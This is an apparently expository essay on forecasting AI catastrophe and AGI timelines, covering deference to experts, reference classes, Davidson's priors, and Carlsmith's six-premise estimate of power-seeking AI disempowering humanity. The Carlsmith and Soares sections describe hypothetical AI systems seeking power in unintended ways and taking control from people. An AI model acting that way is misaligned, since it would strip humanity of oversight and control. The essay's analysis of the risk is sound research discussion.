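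The argument grows stronger with more people. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the typical error of a single guess. But people who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.25, the typical error of the average never falls below half that of a single guess, however many people take part.

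When other people know more, Lewis thinks you should move most or all of the way to their view. Someone who has an atomic clock gains nothing by checking a sundial too. In practice, this means finding the people best placed to answer a question, believing them if they agree with each other, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't.

Lewis responds to people who think they know better than the experts. Economists are still divided over whether minimum wages hurt workers, even though they know the simple proof that a student may learn in an introductory course. Pointing out that experts are biased doesn't help unless you are less biased yourself. If you have evidence that the experts lack, you can show it to them and see whether they change their minds.

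This advice is hard to apply to AI risk, because the people best placed to judge disagree. Even splitting the difference is ambiguous. The simple average of 20% and 0.1% is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.6%, a roughly sixfold difference. The choice of method hardly matters for Adam and Beatrice, where the results are 60% and 62%.

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year, criticizes this kind of modesty. Yudkowsky argues that how far to trust a consensus depends on the incentives behind it. Outsiders shouldn't expect to predict short-term stock prices better than the market, because anyone who spots a mispriced stock can make money by correcting the error. But the officials who ran Japan's central bank faced no personal consequences for keeping monetary policy too tight, and outsiders who knew better couldn't profit by fixing it. In such cases,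 Yudkowsky thinks, a careful outsider can sometimes see that the experts are wrong. He also suspects that appeals to modesty are often really about who has the status to disagree.

In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis reduced this position to two claims: that expert groups fail fairly often, and that people like Yudkowsky can reliably tell when. The second is harder to establish. Lewis found the book's examples weak, because Yudkowsky had taken the argument about Japan from a recognized authority and another success was a treatment tried on one person. Lewis credited Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, on AI, and little else. A commenter on the other side thought the same circle's record was very strong, so appealing to track records only shifted the disagreement to how good the record was.

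Yudkowsky's test about incentives has a mixed result for AI risk. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so no market corrects a consensus that is too optimistic. That is a reason to trust the consensus less, but not much of a reason to trust the dissenters more, since no market corrects them either.

### The philosophers' dispute

Philosophers have argued about a narrower version of this problem for some twenty years. Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. Machuca, in *Disagreement*, describes the two main responses to finding that a peer disagrees. Conciliationists hold that you should become considerably less confident, while steadfasters hold that you may keep your belief with about the same confidence.

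The philosopher David Christensen argues for conciliation with the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither should insist on their own figure before checking, because the disagreement is evidence that somebody has made a mistake, and it could be either of them.

Steadfasters reply that this ignores who reasoned well. If one friend added correctly and got $43, the bill supports $43 even though the other friend made a mistake. This is true, but it is of little use to a friend who can't tell which of them made the mistake.

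Conciliation can undermine itself. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation* asks what a modest person should do if the experts on knowledge reject modesty. Deferring to them would mean giving up deference. Defenders can exempt their own rule, but then they have to explain why it deserves special treatment.

Machuca thinks neither response resolves many real disputes, because people rarely know how good their opponent's evidence is or how reliably their opponent reasons. They also tend to overrate their own abilities and think others are more biased. Arguments about AI risk are more like this than like the restaurant example. Two people who both know the field can disagree about which of them is better placed to judge, and how they would settle that often depends on what they already think about AI.

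### Independent impressions and double counting

People can avoid some of this trouble by keeping two separate estimates. An independent impression is what you would believe if you gave no weight to the fact that other people hold the views they do. An all-things-considered estimate takes their views into account. This distinction differs from the one between inside and outside views, because someone who calculates a base rate without deferring to anyone is taking an outside view but still has an independent impression.

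It is usually better to act on the all-things-considered estimate, but deferring about probabilities alone can mislead. In an example from a comment on *Ingroup deference*, you give your plan a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts give it a 10% chance of earning $100. Suppose you trust yourself and the experts equally. Averaging the chances and the payoffs separately gives a 50% chance of $550, or $275. But the plan is worth $900 on average if you are right and $10 if the experts are right, so its expected value is $455. The first figure is too low because the plan pays more in the case where it is also more likely to work.

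The independent impression is more useful to share with other people. Lewis makes this point with a three-person example, which the table extends to four people and applies to AI risk. Each person forms an impression, looks at the estimates already published, and publishes the average of that impression and those estimates.

| Person | Independent impression | Estimates already published | Publishes |
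|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 20% | none | 20% |
| Beatrice | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Charlie | 2% | 20%, 11% | 11% |
| Dana | 2% | 20%, 11%, 11% | 11% |

Charlie counts Adam's impression once directly and again through Beatrice, whose 11% gives it half the weight. If six more people join with an impression of 2% and follow the same method, they will all publish 11% too. A newcomer then sees ten estimates that average 11.9%, although the ten impressions average only 3.8%. The nine estimates of 11% are not independent confirmation of that figure, because Adam's impression has half the weight in each of them.

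The mistake in this example is treating published estimates as if they were impressions. Nobody is careless or dishonest, and each person is doing roughly what Lewis recommends. Zabel (2017), in *Comment on 'In defence of epistemic modesty'*, observes that most thoughtful people have never considered the difference, so their listeners can't tell which of the two they are hearing. Zabel wants people to state both.

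Something similar may well happen with AI risk. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* describes a strong tendency to give weight to Yudkowsky's views, and attributes to this tendency the influence of a post in which he implied near-certain doom but gave few substantial arguments. Skeptics can defer to one another just as easily, and participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study expected to change their views most if their own peers changed theirs. Ten similar estimates from people who talk to each other may contain little more information than two or three.

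Deference can also help each person while harming the group. One commenter on Lewis's essay described an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each combining their own rough observation with the average of the guesses so far. Individual guesses were most accurate when the average counted for about 78% of each guess, though that figure depends on the simulation's assumptions. But the more people deferred, the more slowly the group's average approached the true weight, because each guess added less new information. People can avoid this conflict by publishing their own impressions and deferring only when they make decisions.

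## Choosing a reference class for advanced AI

Taking an outside view of AI, in the strict sense, requires past cases to compare it with, and it isn't obvious which ones to use. Every case belongs to many classes, which usually have different base rates. For example, 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates, and a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

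Choosing a reference class is a problem for people who define a probability as how often something happens in a class. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that other interpretations have their own versions of the problem, including the one that treats a probability as a degree of belief. Someone whose 20% is a degree of belief still has to decide which past events should influence it, and by how much.

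*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can find out which groupings predicted deaths best and use those. The arrival of AI that outperforms people at nearly everything is an individual case, so by this argument statistical tools cannot settle which reference class to use for it.

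### Four candidate classes

| Reference class | What happened | What it implies for AI | Where the likeness breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared new technologies | Some did great harm, but humanity survived them all | Extinction is very unlikely | Earlier technologies did not pursue goals of their own |
| Predictions of doom | Every prediction of human extinction that has come due has failed | Discount the warnings | Many came from prophecy and offered no mechanism to check |
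| Jumps in economic growth | The economy began to double far faster, and humanity survived | Very fast change, but probably not extinction | People did the thinking before and after each jump |
| More capable species meeting less capable ones | Many large mammals died out after humans arrived | Extinction is a serious possibility | The mammals did not design or train the humans |

The concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study used mammals as their starting reference class. Someone who starts with technologies that people feared will usually end up much less worried.

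A reference class with no extinctions in it doesn't show that the probability of extinction is zero. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, a simple rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that it happens in the next case at 1 in *n* + 2. After 50 feared technologies without an extinction, the rule gives 1 in 52, or about 2%. It would take 998 such technologies to get down to 0.1%. The rule is crude and probably much too pessimistic here, because it gives the very first technology a 50% chance of causing extinction. Still, a list of a few dozen technologies can't support a figure as low as 0.1% without some further argument, such as one about how hard it is to kill everyone.

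The record of feared technologies and prophecies also can't include a case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. Forecasts of lesser disasters don't have this problem, so they make a fairer test. In the 1890s people feared that coal would run out, and in the 1960s they feared that food would. These fears also resemble concerns about AI more than religious prophecies do, because they came with a mechanism that others could examine.

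Large mammals are a selective choice for the reference class of species. Rats and pigeons have thrived around people, and a class of all the species that ever met humans would have a much lower extinction rate. It is hard to say whether humans facing advanced AI would be more like the mammoths or the rats.

### Hanson's growth modes

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog they both wrote for, and much of the argument was about whether past jumps in economic growth are a good guide to that future. Hanson presented his case to a general audience the same year in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. He divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a fairly steady rate.

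| Mode | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering, from about 2 million years ago | Population | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming, from about 10,000 years ago | Population and output | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry, from the past few centuries | Output | About 15 years | About 60 times |

Another jump of this kind would speed up growth by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson concludes that the world economy would then double every week to every month. His own figures give a slower result, since dividing the 15-year doubling time by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument much, because either rate would be unlike anything economists have seen.

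Hanson estimated when the jump might come by counting doublings. The hunting economy doubled nine times, the farming economy seven times, and by 2008 the industrial economy had doubled ten times, which would make the next jump overdue. He also described a more speculative era in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times. If the industrial era lasts that many doublings, the next jump would come by about 2075. He thought it foolish either to ignore these patterns or to expect confidently that they would continue. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke off, Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half.

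Hanson also gives a cause, so the forecast isn't a pure outside view. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so only something that could replace human labor would speed up the whole economy this much. His best guess was computer copies of human brains.

The earlier jumps had produced only moderate inequality between those who moved first and everyone else, so Hanson did not expect an AI in somebody's basement to take over the world. A commenter pointed out that neighbors could see how farmers and factory owners worked and copy them, whereas a company can keep its AI's code on its own servers. The first company to build such an AI might therefore keep its lead longer than the first farmers did.

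Two transitions are also very little data. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, asks why anyone should assume that they belong to a series, let alone one that follows a simple formula. Ege Erdil, whose model of such transitions Holtz was criticizing, replied that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast needs some kind of model. That is a fair defense of using a model, but it doesn't show that Erdil's model is any good.

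Even the number of jumps depends on how one reads the data. Hanson and *Hyperbolic growth* both use the economic historian Bradford DeLong's estimates of past world output, but *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling took. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years, and the next ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. On this reading, growth sped up repeatedly, with no single switch from farming to industry. If every doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a finite time, so growth would explode without any new kind of jump. But the doublings since 1975 have taken 20 years or more, which supports Hanson's view that growth has not been accelerating recently.

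### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that surface similarity is no guide once the underlying causes have changed. His main example in *The Weak Inside View* (2008) is Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months to two years. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced this trend. Yudkowsky argued that if machines that think a million times faster took over the engineering, progress should speed up, however long the old trend had held.

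He listed four differences between advanced AI and the human economy, and thought each was enough to rule out predicting AI's doubling time from the economy's. AI might redesign itself completely, think at the speed of transistors, build things molecule by molecule, and create other minds with goals it had chosen.

Yudkowsky called his own method the "weak inside view". He reasoned from causes but drew only loose conclusions, such as that things should speed up, and gave no doubling times. He thought a precise inside view works best where engineers know the governing laws, as in aerospace, and an outside view works best where there are many similar cases, as with students' homework. He reserved the weak inside view for strange new events, where neither of those works.

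One commenter replied to the example that computers already did more and more of the work of designing chips, yet the doubling time had not shortened, because each generation was harder to design than the last. The commenter added that people who bet on faster or slower progress than the graph showed had generally been wrong. Yudkowsky replied that machines running a million times faster than people could do ten million years' worth of thinking in ten years. On the commenter's view, chips would get only about a hundred times faster in that time. Yudkowsky found this absurd, but admitted that he didn't know how to take the disagreement any further.

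Hanson agreed that comparisons get harder as cases differ more, but he didn't think they ever become useless. He argued that two things can be compared if they fall under some useful common abstraction, and he suspected that Yudkowsky saw nothing comparable to AI because he didn't know the abstractions that social scientists use. Hanson later said he doubted that weak inside views were reliable, and he asked for a record of past cases in which the inside and outside views had disagreed. Yudkowsky had also wondered about such a record, but found it hard to think of a case.

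Chip speed may be a case where understanding the causes of a trend helped more than extrapolating it. For decades the number of steps a chip could perform per second kept rising, but in about 2004 it stalled because smaller transistors leaked too much current. Engineers had described one form of this leakage in 1974, and an industry roadmap from 2001 warned that progress could stall as early as 2003. Someone who only extended the graph would have missed this. But a researcher who looked into the history for the writer Luke Muehlhauser found warnings that the trend might end, and nobody who had predicted that it would. The industry's published targets stayed far too optimistic until 2007. Engineers who knew the causes could see what might stop the trend, but they could not tell whether somebody would find a way around it.

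### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky returned to the debate in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where he complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other by naming a different class. A LessWrong user called taw had classed belief in an explosive growth of machine intelligence with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that none of those had ever come true. Hanson classed AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the point at which human design began to outpace evolution. He would conclude from these that people who expect things to carry on roughly as before will look far too conservative.

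However AI turns out, one side of the debate will be able to say afterward that AI belonged in its reference class. Yudkowsky suspected that people often choose a class because it supports what they already believe, so that what they call an "outside view" is an unexamined inside view.

He also objected to using the outside view to end a discussion. The experiments on students' deadlines drew on many very similar cases, so they give no reason to think that people who ignore arguments about AI will make better predictions about AI.

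Hanson replied that this was unfair, since he had spent more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to end the conversation. But he pointed to a post in which Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next jump as an exception, and had attributed such reasoning partly to a wish to show off inside knowledge. An argument can be a self-serving excuse and still be correct, so the warning justified checking such arguments carefully but not skipping them.

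Rejecting every reference class for AI can favor the side that is concerned about risk. When Yudkowsky accused another critic of playing reference class tennis, a commenter replied that Yudkowsky was playing too, because he had put AI in the class of things that people understand best by ignoring how similar things turned out. If no past case counts, skeptics lose the long record of slow change and failed alarms, which is one of their main reasons for starting with a low probability of catastrophe. The concerned side loses the comparison with mammals but keeps its arguments about how AI systems acquire goals. Skeptics who distrust long theoretical arguments have much less left to rely on.

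### The chance of AGI after 70 years of trying

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used reference classes for the narrower question of when somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The method is to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Every year this person hears how much research is going on and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what the latest systems can do.

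In the simplest version, every year is a trial that might produce AGI, with the same unknown chance each time. If the chance in the first year was 1 in *N*, then after *n* years of failure the chance for the next year is

1 ÷ (*N* + *n*)

The full formula is 1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*). A lower *v* makes failures reduce the estimate faster, and Davidson prefers a *v* of 1 or slightly less.

Laplace's rule is the case in which *N* is 2. After 70 years of failure, from 1956 to 2026, it gives a 1 in 72 chance of success in the next year, so the chance of another failure is 71/72. If that year fails too, the chance that the following year also fails is 72/73, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

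71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 87.7%

because every number between the first 71 and the last 81 cancels out. That leaves about a 12% chance of AGI within ten years.

If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, the same steps give

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379 ≈ 97.4%

and the chance of AGI within ten years is about 2.6%.

Davidson rejects Laplace's rule for this purpose. It implies that researchers starting work in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting each month as a trial raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the research has changed.

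Seventy years without AGI reduce a first-year chance of 1 in 2 to a yearly chance of 1 in 72, but reduce a first-year chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 370. Someone who always thought AGI would probably take centuries has little reason to be surprised that it has taken more than 70 years. The answer therefore depends mostly on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimated using four reference classes. The last column applies the formula to the ten years from 2026.

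| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (conservative) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| Important technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 4.8% |
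| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | About 4.0% |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least informative class because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The ambitious technologies are the most relevant class, but Davidson's list of 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, leaves out the fields that failed. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the best single guess.

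The choice of reference class also includes a start date. Someone could start the count in 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then. This lowers the estimated chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, from about 4% to 0.2%. But ancient years saw far less technical progress than modern ones, and giving them less weight brings the estimate back to about 3%.

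Counting years also ignores that research has been growing faster. When Davidson instead counted increases in total research effort as trials, the central estimate for 2036 rose to 8%, and counting increases in computing power raised it to 15%. Davidson's overall estimate was about 8%, and other inputs that seemed plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the framework useless, because research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success could be used to estimate the chances of later ones. Davidson agrees that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic, and also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they came within a factor of two of the simple model, because they assume nothing about how many steps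 are left. Davidson tested only a few models of this kind, so the similar results are encouraging but not conclusive.

A bigger weakness is that the framework deliberately ignores how close the best systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems at the time were nowhere near AGI. AI has advanced a lot since then, so the omission may now make the estimates too low. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence.

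These figures are estimates of when AGI will arrive, so at most they set an upper limit on the danger from it. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 was only 20%. Someone who accepted that figure, and thought that only AGI could cause a catastrophe, would have to be certain that AGI would be catastrophic to put the risk by 2100 at 20%. Most people who put the risk at 20% presumably have other reasons to expect AGI sooner. Skeptics may expect it just as soon and still consider it safe.

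### Combining several classes

Muehlhauser proposed in 2013 that forecasters stop looking for the one right class. They should use several reference classes and models, combine the results, and then adjust for what is special about the case. Davidson's 8% is an example. It gives a weight of 30% each to the models that count years, research effort and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. A simple weighted average is

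0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% = 8.1%

Davidson's full calculation also moves weight toward the models that found the failure so far least surprising, and gives almost the same answer.

There is a statistical argument for combining models. One standard method averages models by weighting each by the chance that it is the single correct one. As data accumulate, it settles on whichever model is closest to the truth, even if all of them are wrong. In tests by Monteith and colleagues in 2011, a method that looked for the best mixture of models predicted more accurately. Combining models seems a sensible way to think about AI, which may resemble a jump in growth in some ways and the arrival of a more capable species in others.

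Monteith and colleagues could check their mixtures against results, but nobody can do that for AI catastrophe. Suppose two people agree that one reference class implies a risk of 0.1% and another implies 20%. If the first person gives them weights of 90% and 10%, the combined risk is about 2%. If the second person reverses the weights, it is about 18%. They now disagree about the weights instead of the classes, and if they choose the weights by intuition, Kokotajlo's complaint about such averages applies to both of them.

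Adding more reference classes doesn't solve this. "Feared technologies" and "failed predictions of technological doom" contain many of the same events, so a forecaster who includes both classes counts those events twice.

### Stating a range

A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes could report the range of results. For AGI within ten years, the first-year chances considered above give probabilities from about 1% to 12%. Readers won't mistake such a range for precise knowledge, but its ends depend on which classes the forecaster was willing to consider.

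Lohn proposes a more formal version that uses two numbers instead of one probability. Belief is the certainty that something will happen (*C* in Lohn's formula for the die), and Plausibility is 1 − *N*, where *N* is the certainty that it won't. For the half-seen die, a star has a Plausibility of 4/6 because only two faces are known to be blank.

The two invented people in Lohn's earlier example, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%, both have a Belief of 0.05%, but their Plausibility is about 50% and 99.85% respectively. These figures show where the two differ much better than the probabilities did. But a government deciding how much to spend on prevention can do little with a range of 0.05% to 99.85%, and will soon ask for a best guess.

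Combining people's answers again requires a choice. In another of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. This is higher than either expert's own figure because each has some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remaining percentages instead represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses.

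Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and adds that when evidence conflicts, Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability. Lohn's more modest practical recommendation is that policymakers keep asking experts how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

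## Predicting AI risk from causal models

Someone who finds no reference class convincing can instead work out how a catastrophe would come about and estimate the chance of each step. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk.

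The AI systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, so the term includes events that people survive.

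| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | A reason it might be false | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI progress may be too slow | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Narrower tools may do most jobs | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training against power-seeking may work well | 20.8% |
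| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt better safeguards | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may regain control after a disaster that large | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future that AI creates may be good | 5.1% |

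Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true. Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without changing the figures for the individual premises.

Small disagreements about the premises compound. The next table changes the probability of each of the first five premises by the same amount and keeps the sixth at 95%.

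| Change to premises 1 to 5 | Chance that all six are true |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points lower | 0.5% |
| 10 points lower | 1.8% |
| Carlsmith's figures | 5.1% |
| 10 points higher | 12.0% |
| 20 points higher | 24.7% |

Two people who are each within 20 percentage points of Carlsmith on every premise can reach estimates of the total risk that differ by a factor of about 50. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the premises gave a total risk of about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

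### Finding where two people disagree

When someone else estimates the same premises, comparing the individual probabilities is more useful than comparing the totals. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the six premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. That is about 13 times Carlsmith's result, and premises 3 and 5 together account for a factor of about five of that difference.

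On premise 5, Soares thinks that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably also be able to kill everyone, so there may be no smaller disaster to learn from. He also expects society to waste any warning it gets. He argues that COVID-19 cost about $10 trillion and governments still haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but points out how strongly people reacted to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

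Much depends on how governments respond to accidents, which would be hard to guess from the 5% and 69% estimates alone. Some of the gap between them may still come from definitions, because Soares had a slightly different kind of AI in mind.

### Distrust of long chains

A chain of events is never more likely than the least likely event in it. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives the example that Joe Biden being removed from office and Kamala Harris then becoming president could not be more likely than Harris becoming president by any route. Adding detail to a scenario therefore can't make it more likely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is valuable even if the story is unlikely.

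Carlsmith's multiplication already takes this into account, which is why his total is much lower than the probabilities he gives most of his premises. A critic who wants a lower total has to argue that the reasoning behind the premises is worse than it looks. Many skeptics distrust theoretical arguments with several steps, and Carlsmith has a similar doubt. His story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. He adds that most people he talks to about AI risk already worry about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers, but found it difficult.

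To see how much such doubts matter, suppose that each of the six arguments has an independent 10% chance of containing a mistake that makes its premise false, and that Carlsmith has not allowed for this. The chance that none of them contains such a mistake is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the total falls from 5.1% to 2.7%. For the total to fall to 0.1%, each argument would need a 48% chance of such a mistake. Mistakes can also lead Carlsmith to underestimate how likely a premise is, and a catastrophe could still happen by some other route if one of his premises is false.

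So doubts about separate steps are a good reason to lower the estimate somewhat, but a weak reason to lower it to 0.1%. A doubt about the whole picture of AI as a power-seeking planner could lower it much further, because several premises would fail together.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that splitting an outcome into many stages makes it look far too unlikely. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. If Trump had even odds at each hurdle, his chance would have been 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

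The arithmetic is correct if each probability assumes that Trump has passed every earlier stage, but it is hard to imagine how different things would look by then. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's guess that Silver pictured the later stages with his current beliefs about Trump, instead of those he would hold after watching Trump win for months.

People also hesitate to give very high probabilities. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that this implies roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. A forecaster who had read about overconfidence might have thought both figures too high. But someone who refuses to go above 80% for any stage can make any outcome look unlikely by adding stages, since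 ten stages at 80% each give a combined probability of about 11%.

A causal model can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. An argument is conjunctive if several things must all happen, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Treating an optional step as required makes the outcome seem less likely than it is.

Soares suspects that Carlsmith's number is mostly a product of this fallacy. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only slightly reassuring, because he tried to make the two versions consistent.

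Carlsmith had also restated the argument as a case for avoiding this kind of catastrophe, and found a 95% chance of doing so. Soares replied that this was no test, since humanity still needed only one premise to fail. He said a better test would list things that must all go right. As an illustration, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found this helpful, but doubted that survival requires all three. If you were only half sure that it does, and otherwise put survival at 90%, the overall chance of survival would be 56%.

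Some outcomes require a long series of events. Carlsmith's example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after you win the lottery. He thinks an AI catastrophe requires at least two events: someone builds the AI, and people fail to control it.

Listing many alternative routes to catastrophe can make the estimated risk too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes this as the reverse of the error Yudkowsky criticised. Ten routes with a 5% chance each give a total risk of about 40% if they are independent, but the total could be as low as 5% if all ten depend on the same unlikely discovery.

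### Testing both objections on Carlsmith's premises

A made-up example shows how distrust of the theory and Yudkowsky's objection can both be right. Suppose premises 3, 4 and 5 each have an 85% chance of being true if a pessimistic theory of AI is correct and a 10% chance if it isn't, and are otherwise independent.

Someone who gives the theory a 40% chance will give each premise, considered alone, a probability of 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 10% = 40%. Multiplying 40% by itself three times gives 6.4%, but this is wrong. The chance that all three are true is

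0.4 × 0.85³ + 0.6 × 0.10³ ≈ 24.6%

If premise 3 is true, the theory is probably correct, so premise 4 becomes more likely. The correct probabilities for the three premises, in order, are 40%, 74% and 83%. Multiplying these by Carlsmith's figures for the other three premises gives 12.2%, whereas the mistaken method gives 3.2%.

Carlsmith assigned these premises probabilities of 40%, 65% and 40%. The last is lower than the second because a trillion dollars of damage is far short of humanity losing all power. But he told Soares he had been thinking of revising the probability of premise 5 to reflect a stronger link with premise 4. Raising that probability to 80% would by itself bring his overall estimate to about 10%.

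The same example also shows what distrust of the theory can do.

| Chance that the pessimistic theory is correct | Premises 3 to 5 all true | All six premises true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 24.6% | 12.2% |
| 90% | 55.3% | 27.3% |

A skeptic in the top row can accept all of Yudkowsky's points about multiplying and still arrive at a low probability. The disagreement is then about the theory behind the individual steps rather than the steps themselves. Carlsmith suggested a similar shortcut in his replies to Soares, which was to estimate the probability of advanced AI by 2070 and then the probability that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about it. This avoids the multiple-stage fallacy but loses most of the detail that made the six premises useful.

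### Biological anchors

Carlsmith's probability for premise 1, about when advanced AI will be possible, is based largely on forecasts made outside his report. If he were certain of this premise and his probabilities for the others stayed the same, his overall estimate would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Those probabilities might change, however, because people would have less time to learn how to control AI if it arrived early. Soares would be much more hopeful if advanced AI came after 2070.

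Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was an influential forecast of this kind. It estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain and when that much would be available, treating better algorithms as extra computing power. Its median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. The model combines methods that people associate with both the inside and outside views. It uses the brain as a comparison case and the growth of computing power as a trend, but it also makes a causal claim about how computing power affects ability.

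Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain's computing power reveals little about how much AI will need, because brains and computers work so differently. The amount AI needs depends on the method, which nobody knew. This is a strong objection to trusting the predicted date, though it doesn't provide a better estimate.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, along with a model of when this might happen. One version of the model used data from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. The model started from 15-minute tasks and predicted when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's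 best programmers much faster and in many copies.

In the more aggressive of its two main curves, the first doubling of task length took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that these times add up to a finite number:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 45 months

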